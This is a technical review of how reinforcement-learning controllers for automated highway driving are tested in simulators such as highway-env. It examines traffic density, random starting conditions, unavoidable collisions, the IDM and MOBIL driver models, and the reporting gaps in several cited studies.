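In Zhou and colleagues' results table, their cooperative method, MA2C, has a lower mean score in middle and high traffic than MADQN, a multi-agent version of a standard method that learns the value of each action. In high traffic the gap is almost 16 points. MA2C loses nearly half its score between low and high traffic, while MADQN's hardly changes. Cooperation should matter most in heavy traffic, where there are more cars to cooperate with. These results do not support the abstract's claim that MA2C "consistently outperforms several state-of-the-art benchmarks" in efficiency, safety and comfort.

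Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that MADQN has higher means, but argue that its larger deviations may cause unstable training and safety problems. They may be right, since an occasional crash, with its penalty of 200, would produce a wide spread. But erratic driving without crashes would too, and they don't report a collision rate, which would show whether crashes were involved.

Mean reward cannot replace the crash rate, even with a penalty of 200 points per crash, and neither can highway-env's default score. For example, a controller that earns 60 points per episode before penalties averages 50 if it crashes once in 20 episodes. It scores higher than a controller that never crashes and averages 45. These figures are invented, but they are close to those in the middle column.

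Zhou and colleagues show one cooperative lane change in detail. At step 20, four seconds into the episode, car 6 is about to change lanes to gain speed, and car 7 begins to slow down. By step 28, car 6 is speeding up and crossing while car 7 is still slowing. At step 40 the lane change is complete and car 7 speeds up again. The manoeuvre takes four seconds, a fifth of the episode. Car 7 appears to cooperate, and the shared reward gives it a reason to make room, but a car trained only to keep its distance would also brake for a car cutting in. To tell whether car 7 is cooperating, Zhou and colleagues would have to replay the episode with car 7 trained only on its own reward.

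### How crowded the road is

Whether cars have to compete for gaps depends on traffic density. Molina-Masegosa and colleagues describe 10 cars per kilometre of lane as light, free-flowing traffic and 40 as very dense. Zhou and colleagues' high traffic level, 8 to 12 cars on 1.04 kilometres of lane, would count as light on that scale, unless the random starting places bunch the cars together. Even with 12 cars, each has 87 metres of lane on average, more than three seconds of driving at 27 m/s.

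The choice of lane-changing rule has little effect in light traffic. Molina-Masegosa and colleagues compared their rule, which sorts cars into lanes by the speed each would like to drive, with a widely used rule based only on the nearest cars. At 20 cars per kilometre of lane, traffic averaged 91.7 km/h with their rule and 87.2 km/h with the other. The two rules gave similar speeds at very low densities, where cars could change lanes freely, and at very high densities, where hardly any car could. Molina-Masegosa and colleagues also cite an earlier review, which found that many evaluations of cooperative lane changing used free-flowing traffic.

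The two-lane ring of Wu and colleagues is at the other extreme, with 44 cars on a 230-metre track, 22 in each lane. Each 5-metre car has about 10.5 metres of lane. Another car would fit into the remaining gap with less than half a metre to spare, so almost no car can change lanes unless another makes room first.

Six of the cars are automated and start one behind another in the outer lane. They learned to spread out, three to a lane, and prevented stop-and-go waves in both lanes. Average speed was 3.66 m/s, 6 per cent above the 3.45 m/s of perfectly smooth traffic of simulated human drivers. Wu and colleagues' summary of results gives speed gains of 4, 27 and 6 per cent for the three ring-road tests and more than 40 per cent only for the tests at an intersection, although they write in their abstract that automated cars raised average speed by at least 40 per cent "in all cases".

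A single learned controller received the position, speed and lane of all 44 cars and steered all six automated ones, so the automated cars did not have to negotiate with each other. Real cars would lack this advantage. Wu and colleagues again measured speed and did not report collisions.

| Test | Lanes in one direction | Cars per km of lane | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, high traffic | 2 | 8 to 12 | mean reward |
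| Mu and colleagues | 3 | about 20 | share of automated cars in platoons |
| Molina-Masegosa and colleagues | 3 | 10 to 40 | speed |
| Kekatos and colleagues, before the lane change | 2 | 34 | formal requirements |
| Wu and colleagues, two-lane ring | 2 | 96 | speed |

### Two cars, one gap

On a two-lane road, two cars stuck behind the same truck may both aim for the one gap beside it. With three lanes, two cars on opposite sides of the middle lane may also check the same gap, find it empty and start to cross at the same time.

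Mu and colleagues deal with this through an arbiter, a part of the simulator that handles all requests for gaps. Once a second, it goes through the cars from the front of the traffic to the back. The first car to request a gap reserves it, and any later car that requests the same gap waits for the next round. The arbiter receives every request at once and its answers arrive instantly, whereas real cars would have to reach the same result by radio, with delays and lost messages.

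A second layer lets an automated car change lanes only if the time to collision with cars in the target lane exceeds 2.5 seconds. Time to collision is the time until two cars would touch if both kept their present speeds. This layer would prevent the slow car from merging in the earlier example from Kekatos and colleagues, because the tail car would reach it in about 1.5 seconds. But two cars at the same speed would never touch, however close they are, so the layer as described would let a car move in 3 metres ahead of another. A sound check needs both time to collision and time headway.

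These lane changes are meant to form platoons. A controller that optimizes only for speed may leave a platoon to follow a faster human driver. Mu and colleagues instead give all the automated cars a shared reward for driving in platoons and staying in them. In one example, three automated cars start in separate lanes. Under a simple rule that sends each car towards the nearest connected car, two join up and the third drives alone. With the learned policy, the cars in the outer lanes both move to the middle and all three drive together.

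The test road is 3,000 metres long and carries 24 cars for 80 seconds. For each share of automated cars, Mu and colleagues ran 100 test episodes with one fixed seed, so every method faced the same starting states. When half the cars were automated, 89 per cent of the automated cars drove in platoons under the learned policy, compared with 79 per cent under the simple platoon-seeking rule and 70 per cent under MOBIL, a standard lane-changing rule that seeks speed.

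The gains for traffic are much smaller. Estimated road capacity was 1,909 cars per hour per lane with the learned policy and 1,884 with the platoon-seeking rule, a difference of 1.3 per cent. The 25 per cent gain over that rule reported in the abstract comes from the test with the fewest automated cars, three out of 24. In that test the share in platoons rose from 28 to 35 per cent, but capacity rose only from 1,454 to 1,457. The learned policy also changed lanes more often, which creates more chances to misjudge a gap. In the test where half the cars were automated, it made about 1.5 lane changes per automated car, against 0.4 with the rule.

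None of the learned policies had a collision in any test, while MOBIL crashed in up to 2 per cent of episodes. The learned policies drove with the arbiter and the time-to-collision check, and MOBIL had only its own gap check. The collision figures therefore compare complete systems and don't show that the learned policy itself chooses safer gaps. Mu and colleagues did not report how it performs without those two layers.

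### What a straight, one-way road leaves out

On a straight road with two open lanes, no car ever has to change lanes. A controller can avoid every difficult gap by keeping the car in its lane. The car loses some speed, but the controller's collision rate will look excellent. An on-ramp or a closed lane removes that option, because the car must find a gap before its lane ends.

Molina-Masegosa and colleagues tested this with a stationary obstacle in the right lane of a 5-kilometre highway. They ran 40 simulations at each traffic density, each recording more than 1,500 seconds of driving. Cars that sensed only their neighbours began to change lanes when they reached the obstacle or the queue behind it, and by then gaps were scarce. Cars that received the speeds of others up to 500 metres ahead moved over much earlier, and a sixth to a quarter as many got stuck, a benefit of cooperation that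 would not show up on a road without obstacles.

Their traffic also included 20 per cent trucks, which had a target speed of about 80 km/h, compared with about 120 km/h for cars. Speed differences like these give drivers a reason to overtake. A 16-metre truck also needs a gap 11 metres longer than a 5-metre car does, and training only with cars of one size would not teach a controller to allow for this.

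Driving through a curve uses some of the grip that a lane change needs. On a connecting road with a radius of 100 metres, a car at 20 m/s has a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s². A lane change like the one in Mu and colleagues' simulator adds up to 2.8 m/s² at its peak. If the curve and the lane change pull in the same direction, the total is 6.8 m/s². Tyres can provide 7.8 m/s² at the friction coefficient of 0.8 that Kekatos and colleagues use, so little grip is left. On a wet road the car could slide.

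highway-env does offer other layouts. The Farama Foundation lists a highway exit that a car must reach across several lanes, a racetrack with bends, and a two-way road on which overtaking means facing oncoming traffic. Each is a separate test, with its own road and its own risks, and a low collision rate on the straight highway does not carry over to any of them.

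## Random starting speeds and spacings

A controller that always starts from the same positions and speeds in training can do well by memorising. It may learn to brake in the sixth second because a gap always closes then, and crash if the gap closes in the fifth. Random starts make memorising much harder. In testing, they sample many situations, so the collision rate estimates how often the controller fails across that range.

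Even a small test has many possible starts. Lu, Tian and Lin (2025), in *Adaptive Evolutionary Framework for Safe, Efficient, and Cooperative Autonomous Vehicle Interactions*, simulate four automated cars on a one-lane and a two-lane highway. They randomly draw each car's speed from 10 to 20 m/s and each distance between neighbours from 10 to 20 metres, so each start has seven random numbers. Even if each number could only be low, medium or high, there would be 2,187 different starts, but the paper's collision counts come from 100 runs per road. Catch-up and Slow-down vary only one number.

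*Assessing and Accelerating Coverage in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2020 paper on how much of the possible driving a set of tests covers, treats the initial placement of the cars as the most important source of randomness in highway-env. A collision rate therefore depends on how the starting conditions are drawn as well as on the controller.

Even with random starts, a controller can still do a milder kind of memorising. If training and testing draw starting speeds and spacings from the same ranges, the controller only has to cope with those ranges. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, warn that engineers can overfit a car to a set of test scenarios, and that passing them is weak evidence about other scenarios.

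### How highway-env places the cars

highway-env builds its traffic one car at a time. For each car, the Farama Foundation's placement function picks a lane at random, with every lane equally likely. It then draws a speed uniformly between 0.7 and 0.8 of the speed limit, which is 21 to 24 m/s at the default limit of 30 m/s. From the speed $v$ and the number of lanes $n$ it calculates a distance

$$d = \frac{12 + v}{k}\; e^{-5n/40}\; u$$

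where $k$ is the traffic density setting (1 by default) and $u$ is a random factor between 0.9 and 1.1. Finally, it finds the car furthest along the road, in any lane, and puts the new car $d$ metres ahead of it. The function's own description has new cars going behind the last vehicle, but the code adds $d$ to the largest position on the road, so they go in front.

The distance runs from centre to centre, so the clear road between two cars in the same lane is 5 metres shorter. For a new car at 22.5 m/s the formula gives these values:

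| Lanes | Distance to the previous car placed | Average cars per km of lane |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 to 33 m | 33 |
| 2 | 24 to 30 m | 19 |
| 3 | 21 to 26 m | 14 |
| 4 | 19 to 23 m | 12 |

The exponential factor places cars closer together as lanes are added, but not by enough to keep the density in each lane constant. A one-lane test has almost three times as many cars per kilometre of lane as the four-lane default. Comparing collision rates on one and two lanes at the same density setting therefore also means comparing dense traffic with fairly light traffic. Setting $k$ to about 1.8 on the two-lane road would remove this difference in density.

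Each new car is placed ahead of every earlier one, so no two cars start side by side. On two lanes, a car that changed lanes at the start would have at least 18 metres of clear road both in front and behind. The competition for gaps that makes two lanes difficult can therefore develop only during the run, as faster cars catch up with slower ones.

The order of placement also fixes where the test car starts. The Farama Foundation's highway code creates it first, at 25 m/s, and then adds all the traffic, so a single test car starts behind every other car. It also starts 1 to 4 m/s faster than each of them. Until it overtakes another car, no car can hit it from behind or be cut off when it changes lanes.

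The `ego_spacing` setting, 2 by default, multiplies the usual spacing when the program places a test car. With a single test car, the road is still empty when the program applies the factor, so it only moves the test car further along and the distance to the car ahead stays the same. With several test cars, each one after the first gets the extra room behind it.

The placement function doesn't check whether cars overlap. They cannot overlap at the default density, but on two lanes with $k$ set to 5, the distance between two cars can fall to 4.6 metres. If they are in the same lane, the run starts with a collision.

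### Arrivals, fixed ranges and grids

Zheng, Yan and Wu (2024), in *Multi-agent Path Finding for Mixed Autonomy Traffic Coordination*, let cars enter throughout the run instead of placing them all at the start. In their modified highway-env, 2,500 or 3,000 cars an hour enter a 460-metre stretch with a merging lane, at speeds drawn uniformly from 25 to 35 m/s. At the higher rate, a car enters every 1.2 seconds on average, so an 80-second run includes about 67 arrivals and tests dozens of new encounters.

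Zheng and colleagues remove crashed cars from the road, so each collision leaves less traffic for the cars that follow. They acknowledge that this makes the travel times of crash-prone controllers look better than they should. It probably makes those controllers' collision rates look too low as well.

Molina-Masegosa and colleagues started all vehicles at constant rather than random spacing. Vehicles that reach one end of their highway re-enter at the other, so the number of vehicles on the road stays the same. Starting conditions matter less in longer runs, but they strongly affect the results of a 20-second episode.

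Researchers can also choose starting speeds that put the test car under pressure. In *Automated Lane Change Decision Making using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the cars in front of the test car start at 10 to 12 m/s, the test car at 10 to 15 m/s and the cars behind it at 15 to 25 m/s. The test car has slow traffic ahead and faster traffic coming up behind, a combination that highway-env's default start never produces.

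A test can vary the cars' starting speeds widely but their positions very little. *CARGO* (2026), a study of cooperative merging in a modified highway-env, draws speeds from 20 to 30 m/s but places the cars at predefined points on the road and shifts each by at most 1.5 metres. All methods face the same 300 starts at each traffic density (100 for each of three evaluation seeds), which makes the comparison fair. At the highest density, the best method completed the merge in only 31 per cent of episodes. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of those starts made a merge possible for any controller.

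In *A Systematic Study of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Schester and Ortiz (2024) trained a controller for highway merging from random starts but tested it on a grid. The grid varied the length of the ramp from 10 to 100 metres and the merging car's starting position from 20 metres behind the nearest highway car to 20 metres ahead of it. They repeated the grid with gaps of 5 to 100 metres between the highway cars, against traffic that held its speed, accelerated at random or reacted.

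Testing a grid of starting conditions shows where a controller fails, while random sampling is mainly useful for estimating how often it fails. In the busier version of their test, with two merging cars, the controller had no collisions on a 100-metre ramp at any starting offset except −20 metres, where half the tests ended in one. An average over the whole table would hide that failure. Grids become impractical quickly as variables are added. Testing five values for each of the seven numbers in Lu and colleagues' starts would take 78,125 runs.

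### Starts that are already lost

Some random starts make a crash unavoidable. Suppose a car starts at 30 m/s behind one holding a steady 20 m/s, and the rear car can brake at 8 m/s², about what tyres allow on a dry road. It needs 1.25 seconds to slow to 20 m/s. The gap closes at an average of 5 m/s during that time, so the rear car must start at least 6.25 metres back to avoid a collision by braking.

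If the car ahead brakes to a standstill instead, it travels another 25 metres and the rear car 56.25 metres. The rear car then needs 31.25 metres, five times as much. With $v_r$ for the speed of the rear car, $v_f$ for the speed of the front car and $a$ for the braking of both, the two distances are

$$\frac{(v_r - v_f)^2}{2a} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{v_r^2 - v_f^2}{2a}$$

With a starting gap of 5 metres, the rear car cannot avoid a collision on a single lane unless the front car speeds up. With a gap of 20 metres, whether they collide depends on what the front car does. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) uses "inevitable collision state", a robotics term that Fraichard and Asama introduced, for a state from which every possible path ends in a collision.

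These distances assume that the rear car brakes at once. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add a response time $\rho$, during which the rear car may even speed up. Their safe distance between the front of the rear car and the back of the car ahead is

$$d_{\min} = \left[\, v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{acc}}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho\, a_{\text{acc}})^2}{2a_{\text{rear}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{front}}} \right]_+$$

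The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, with $a_{\text{acc}}$ as its highest acceleration in that time. The third is its braking distance at no less than $a_{\text{rear}}$, and the last is the braking distance of the front car at no more than $a_{\text{front}}$. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero. For the same two cars, at 30 and 20 m/s, the answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

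| Assumptions | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| Front car holds its speed, rear car brakes at once at 8 m/s² | 6.25 m |
| Front car brakes to a stop at 8 m/s², rear car brakes at once at 8 m/s² | 31.25 m |
| The same, with a response time of 0.2 s | 37.25 m |
| The same, with a response time of 1 s | 61.25 m |
| Rear car also accelerates at 2.5 m/s² during that second | 72.3 m |
| Rear car then brakes at only 4 m/s² | 138.3 m |

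Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, because a car that assumes the worst about everyone keeps such long distances that traffic cannot flow. They call a distance below $d_{\min}$ "dangerous", but the rear car can still avoid a collision if the front car brakes less hard than in the worst case. Their proof that a car following the rule never hits the car ahead assumes that it starts at a safe distance. Many safety filters (layers that check each action before the car carries it out) rely on the same assumption.

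highway-env's default one-lane start looks comfortable by the first of these standards and poor by the stricter ones. The test car travels at 25 m/s, with 21 to 30 metres of clear road behind a car doing 21 to 24 m/s. It needs at most 1 metre if that car holds its speed. By Farama Foundation's default, however, the controller decides only once a second. If the car ahead began an emergency stop just after a decision and the test car held its speed until the next one, it would need 28 to 37 metres. About 98 per cent of the random starts offer less than they would need in that case. Whether this ever causes a crash depends on how hard the simulated drivers brake.

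Arrival-rate tests can come closer to the limit. If two cars entered the same lane half a second apart, the first at 25 m/s and the second at 35 m/s, the gap between them would be 7.5 metres, and the second car would use 6.25 metres of it slowing to the speed of the first. Zheng and colleagues give no minimum distance between arriving cars that would rule this out.

A second lane gives a car another way to avoid a crash. A car at 30 m/s needs 56 metres to stop behind a wreck, but it can move 2 metres sideways, its own width, in about 0.7 seconds at a sideways acceleration of 8 m/s², which takes only 21 metres. The next lane has to be free, though, and tyres that are already braking hard have little grip left for steering. *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data*, from 2024, accounts for both conditions. It takes the future paths of the surrounding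 cars as given and uses optimisation to look for any evasive path within a combined limit on braking and steering. If none exists, the collision is unavoidable from that moment.

### The floor under the collision rate

Lost starts put a floor under the collision rate that no controller can get below. If a share $q$ of the starts is lost and the controller crashes in a share $p$ of the others, the measured rate is

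$$q + (1-q)\,p$$

Suppose a crash is unavoidable in 5 per cent of random starts, and two controllers crash in 1 and 2 per cent of the rest. Their overall crash rates are then 5.95 and 6.9 per cent. The second controller is twice as likely to cause an avoidable crash, but its overall crash rate is only 16 per cent higher.

The share of runs with an unavoidable collision depends on how researchers draw the starting speeds and spacings. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) fitted the starting values to real driving data and simulated a skilled, attentive human driver. The driver could not avoid a collision in about 1 of 1,300 scenarios in which the car ahead slows down, 1 of 490 cut-ins and 1 of 390,000 approaches to a slower car.

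Hand-built tests can have a much higher minimum collision rate. Schester and Ortiz calculated the best possible result for 90 combinations of ramp length and starting offset. In 24 of them, all with ramps of 40 metres or less, a collision followed even with ideal acceleration, though some of these cases assume that the highway car holds its speed instead of making room. The average collision rate over such a table depends as much on how many short ramps the researchers included as on the controller.

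Their floor is not exact either. In 8 of the 24 cells, their learned controller collided less often than the minimum in the ideal table. On a 40-metre ramp with an offset of +2 metres, for instance, it collided in 15 per cent of tests, while the table gives 100 per cent. A floor is valid only for the conditions used to calculate it, and the difference may arise because the ideal table holds starting speed and car length constant while the tests mix several gaps and kinds of traffic.

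The starts in Lu and colleagues' one-lane test look harsh. If the starting distances are measured from centre to centre and the cars are 5 metres long, the gaps are only 5 to 15 metres. If the front car in a pair braked at 8 m/s² to a standstill, the car behind could not avoid hitting it in about 12 per cent of pairs, even with an instant response. Roughly 35 per cent of runs would contain at least one such pair. If the distances are measured from bumper to bumper, these figures fall to about 3 and 10 per cent.

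However, the front car does not have to brake, since all four cars follow the method under test. If it holds its speed, only about one pair in 4,000 cannot avoid a collision. Yet the best method, in which cars copy successful neighbours or try out new speeds, averaged about 1.5 collisions per run on one lane, and the worst about 4.5. The random starts cannot explain these averages, but some of the collisions may be near misses, because Lu and colleagues count a collision whenever two cars in the same lane come closer than a set safe distance.

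The simplest way to remove the floor is to discard every dangerous start. *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020) does this on a single lane 600 metres long. It calculates a safe distance that allows for a response time, then places the leading car at that distance or up to 40 metres beyond it. For a car travelling at 30 m/s behind one at 20 m/s, with braking at 8 m/s² and a response time of one second, the starting gap would be 61 to 101 metres. A collision in such a test is almost certainly the controller's fault, which makes the test useful for finding flaws in the controller.

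But a rule that keeps only safe starting distances removes difficult starts that a good controller could survive, along with those where a crash is unavoidable. Real drivers do cut in at 10 metres, so the collision rate then describes only driving among people who always leave enough room. Researchers can put some of the danger back during the run. In *How to Learn from Risk* (2022), a random car in front of the test car makes an emergency stop every three seconds, and others suddenly change their desired speed. Training with these disturbances made the controller noticeably safer.

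A better solution is to keep all the starts and label those where a crash is unavoidable. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), which inserts sudden hazards into a self-driving car's path, marks a case as unavoidable if braking at any constant rate up to 8 m/s² cannot prevent the collision. The rule does not depend on the system under test, so a crash cannot be labelled unavoidable just because the system drove badly. Unavoidable cases occurred only when the hazard appeared half a second ahead, where they made up 22 per cent of the samples in one dataset and 28 per cent in the other. The benchmark reports results with and without these cases, and leaving them out changed the measured improvements by at most 0.2 percentage points. The rule considers only braking, so on a road with a free second lane it would label some crashes as unavoidable even though the car could steer around the hazard.

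Labels of this kind also help to explain individual crashes. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) tested Autoware, an open-source self-driving system, against a car turning right into its path. Six runs ended in a collision, all from starts with a time to collision of 1.14 to 1.25 seconds. The braking needed to avoid these collisions was physically possible, but Autoware did not brake at all.

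UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane without a driver's help, forbids collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. It uses a simulated skilled driver to decide which collisions are preventable. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) compared simulations of recorded traffic with simulations of the same events reduced to a few parameters, and found that the simplification can change the result. Two cars' speeds and the gap between them may therefore be too little information to decide whether a collision was preventable.

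### What independent draws miss

Most of these tests draw each speed and spacing independently, but *Experimental study of short range interactions in vehicular traffic* (2009) found strong correlations between the speeds of successive cars in measurements of highway traffic. The correlation could reach 0.6 even between a car's speed and that of the seventh car behind it six or seven seconds later.

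Whether starting speeds are drawn independently or correlated changes how often a fast car starts close behind a slow one. If two speeds are drawn independently and uniformly between 10 and 20 m/s, the rear car is more than 5 m/s faster in one pair out of eight. If they instead follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation and a correlation of 0.6, that happens in about one pair out of 38. Independent draws therefore give a test many high closing speeds that real drivers seldom meet, because a driver has usually slowed down by the time they are close behind a slower car.

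Spacing also depends on speed. *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* (2026) found that the distribution of time headways has a long tail of large values and changes shape as speed rises. *Modeling Headway in Heterogeneous and Mixed Traffic Flow* (2025) cites work that models headway and speed jointly, and studies in which different formulas best fit free-flowing and congested traffic.

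Two older studies suggest that simulations can safely draw some starting values independently. *Theoretical predictions for vehicular headways and their clusters* (2012) sorted traffic by density and found only a weak correlation (0.05 to 0.30) between a car's speed and its gap within each group. Much of the link evidently comes from density, as crowded roads have both short gaps and low speeds. *Moment analysis of highway-traffic clearance distribution* (2017) found almost no correlation between the spacings in neighbouring lanes. A reasonable generator could therefore choose a density first, then draw gaps to match it, separately for each lane, and give successive cars related speeds.

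By that standard, highway-env gets some things right, since its starting speeds differ by at most 4 m/s and its spacing grows with speed. Its lanes are less realistic because a car placed in one lane keeps the next car from starting beside it in another. If two lanes were filled independently, with the same average spacing as in the default two-lane test, about one car in five would start at least partly alongside another. In highway-env no car does, so the starting layout leaves out the cars that a driver changing lanes most needs to notice.

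Drawing each gap independently also makes several short gaps in a row too rare, and a chain collision needs such a sequence. In real traffic, the shortest headways are concentrated in the left lane, where people drive more aggressively, so short gaps tend to occur together. Suppose each run draws three gaps independently, and one tenth of all gaps are dangerously short. All three will be short in one run out of a thousand on average, so a test of 100 runs has less than a 10 per cent chance of including even one such run.

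Testing a car in ordinary traffic requires different starting conditions from testing it in rare, dangerous situations. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) uses a separate test for each. One checks individual driving skills in cases of increasing risk, with other road users behaving aggressively in the hardest ones. The other drives the car through simulated natural traffic to find failures that may appear only at scale. Highway starts with speeds and spacings drawn uniformly at random include too many odd combinations to represent normal driving and too few dangerous ones to test a controller thoroughly.

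## The simulated human drivers

Two tests that start from the same speeds and spacings can produce very different collision rates if the other drivers behave differently. In *Apollo World* (2026), a driving simulator with adjustable traffic, the test car's collision rate in a set of scenes with dense interactions was 3.8 per cent with the default drivers, 2.1 per cent with the most cautious ones and 15.6 per cent with the most aggressive.

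Most simulated highways don't offer such a dial. Their drivers follow two formulas, one for keeping distance and one for changing lanes.

### Keeping distance: the Intelligent Driver Model

Martin Treiber, Ansgar Hennecke and Dirk Helbing published the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) in 2000. It sets a car's acceleration from its own speed $v$, the distance $d$ to the car ahead, and $\Delta v$, the amount by which it is faster than that car. highway-env's *Behavior* gives the formula:

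$$\dot{v} = a\,\big(1 - (v/v_0)^{\delta}\big) - a\,(d^*/d)^2, \qquad d^* = d_0 + v\left(T + \frac{\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}\right)$$

On an empty road only the speed term matters, and the car accelerates until it reaches its desired speed $v_0$. With a car ahead, the driver also brakes according to the ratio of a desired distance $d^*$ to the actual distance. The desired distance grows with speed, and grows further when the car is closing in on the one ahead. Because the formula squares the ratio, halving the actual distance quadruples this braking term.

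The values come from highway-env's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.behavior*:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in highway-env |
|---|---|---|
| $v_0$ | speed on an empty road | differs from car to car |
| $a$ | comfortable acceleration | 3 m/s² |
| $b$ | comfortable braking | 5 m/s² |
| $d_0$ | distance in standing traffic | 10 m |
| $T$ | time gap to the car ahead | 1.5 s |
| $\delta$ | how late the acceleration fades as the car nears $v_0$ | 4 |

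Distances again run from centre to centre, so the 10 metres in standing traffic leave 5 metres of clear road between cars. The program also limits acceleration and braking to 6 m/s². More recent code for highway-env draws $\delta$ at random for each car, so the drivers differ slightly.

With these values, nearly the whole line of cars brakes hard in the first instant of the default one-lane run. The cars start about 30 metres apart at around 22.5 m/s, where the desired distance is 10 + 33.75 = 43.75 metres. A driver already at its desired speed therefore brakes at 3 × (43.75/30)² = 6.4 m/s², which the program limits to 6 m/s². Even a driver with a desired speed of 30 m/s would brake at 4.3 m/s².

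If the drivers start at their desired speeds, the line of cars slows to about 18 m/s within a second and drifts towards 12 m/s, at least until the cars at the front have opened up more room. The test car arrives from behind at 25 m/s. If it holds that speed, it hits the car ahead after roughly three seconds. A controller whose commands cannot slow the car to about 12 m/s has little chance of avoiding a crash on this road, so researchers should check the range of speeds their commands allow before blaming the policy.

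### Changing lanes: MOBIL

Arne Kesting, Treiber and Helbing published the lane-changing rule in 2007. Its name, MOBIL, stands for "minimizing overall braking induced by lane change". The rule uses IDM to predict how hard the nearby cars would accelerate or brake with the lane change and without it. A driver changes lanes only if both of these conditions hold:

$$\tilde{a}_n \ge -b_{\text{safe}}$$

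$$(\tilde{a}_c - a_c) + p\,\big[(\tilde{a}_n - a_n) + (\tilde{a}_o - a_o)\big] \ge \Delta a_{\text{th}}$$

Here $a$ is a car's acceleration without the lane change and $\tilde{a}$ is its acceleration with it. The letter $c$ stands for the car that may change lanes, $n$ for its new follower and $o$ for its old one. The upper condition ensures that the new follower does not have to brake harder than $b_{\text{safe}}$. The lower condition requires the driver's own gain in acceleration, plus the followers' gains multiplied by a politeness factor $p$, to reach the threshold $\Delta a_{\text{th}}$.

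highway-env sets $b_{\text{safe}}$ to 2 m/s², $p$ to 0 and $\Delta a_{\text{th}}$ to 0.2 m/s². Each driver considers a change once a second. With $p$ at 0, the drivers give no weight to what a lane change costs the cars behind, as long as the new follower's predicted braking stays within the limit. A driver who has begun to change lanes goes back if another car is moving into the same lane a short way ahead.

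### One cut-in with highway-env's numbers

Suppose a simulated driver is travelling at 22 m/s in the right lane and wants to go 24 m/s. A car 50 metres ahead is doing 20 m/s. The left lane is empty ahead, but the test car is in that lane 40 metres behind the driver, approaching at its target speed of 25 m/s.

1. The driver works out the cost of staying. The desired distance is 10 + 33 + 5.7 = 48.7 metres, and the acceleration is 3 × (1 − 0.71 − 0.95), or about −2.0 m/s². The driver would have to brake.
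2. In the left lane there is no car ahead, so the acceleration would be 3 × (1 − 0.71), or about 0.9 m/s². The gain is 2.8 m/s², far above the threshold of 0.2.
3. The driver then predicts the test car's response. The test car would be closing at 3 m/s, its desired distance would be 10 + 37.5 + 9.7 = 57.2 metres, and it would brake at 3 × (57.2/40)² = 6.1 m/s².
4. That is more than the 2 m/s² that highway-env allows, so the driver stays in the right lane.

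Zhou and colleagues set the limit at 9 m/s², which lets the same driver change lanes. They also vary the politeness factor between 0 and 1, because they consider it unrealistic to test against a single kind of human driver. A fully polite driver would stay in lane, because the test car's loss of 6.1 is greater than the driver's gain of 2.8.

| Braking limit | Politeness | Shortest distance at which the driver moves in front of the test car | Clear road left |
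|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² (highway-env's default) | 0 | 70 m | 65 m |
| 9 m/s² | 0 | 33 m | 28 m |
| 9 m/s² | 1 | 61 m | 56 m |

The default drivers have a politeness of zero, but on the default two-lane road, where successive cars start 24 to 30 metres apart, no driver can at first move in front of the car placed directly behind it. A controller can pass many episodes there without facing a close cut-in.

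The 9 m/s² limit is milder than it sounds if the other settings stay at their defaults. It applies to the braking that IDM calculates, which is very strong at short distances. With 28 metres of clear road and a closing speed of 3 m/s, the test car needs to brake at only 0.16 m/s² to avoid a collision. A simulated driver could not brake at 9 m/s² anyway, because the program caps braking at 6 m/s². Tests with either setting therefore contain few cut-ins of the kind that cause crashes on real roads, where drivers sometimes leave a gap of 10 metres.

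MOBIL also predicts the test car's braking as if IDM controlled that car, although it does not. The prediction uses the test car's stored target speed. If the car is still doing 25 m/s but its target is now 30, the formula predicts less braking, and the driver will cut in at 53 metres instead of 70. Simulated drivers therefore cut in closer to a car whose policy sets a higher target speed, although real drivers could not know the target. A test car that steers directly appears to have no stored target speed. In that case the code fills in a value near zero, the predicted braking becomes enormous, and no simulated driver ever moves in front of that car. A direct-steering controller and one that uses the built-in commands would then be tested in different traffic.

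### Shortcuts that change the result

The simulated drivers react instantly, so they can prevent collisions that a controller's mistakes would otherwise cause. Suppose the test car, travelling at 20 m/s, pulls in 5 metres ahead of a driver doing 25 m/s. The driver immediately brakes at 6 m/s², and the gap shrinks by only 2.1 metres before the speeds match, so the cars don't collide. A person who took one second to respond would use up all 5 metres before braking.

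Other studies remove some of the drivers' behaviour. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (Fischer, Steiner and colleagues, 2025; first published in 2023) tested a single self-driving car on a three-lane road in highway-env. The other cars did not change lanes, and they reacted to the test car only once it was in their lane. The paper's controller, in which a learned policy proposes a path and an optimiser refines it, still crashed or left the road in 21.5 per cent of 1,000 episodes in light traffic and 35.3 per cent in dense traffic. The optimiser alone failed in 62.5 and 78.8 per cent respectively.

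The other drivers could not cut in, so none of those failures began that way. The comparison between the methods holds for this road, but it gives no evidence about how any of the methods would handle a cut-in. The other drivers also could not move over to make room for a merging car, as people often do.

The Farama Foundation has switched off collisions between simulated drivers in the fast version of highway-env, so two of them can pass through each other and keep driving. In the standard version they would crash. A crashed driver no longer steers or brakes, so the test car might come upon a wreck. A controller tested only on the fast version never has to avoid a pile-up that other drivers caused.

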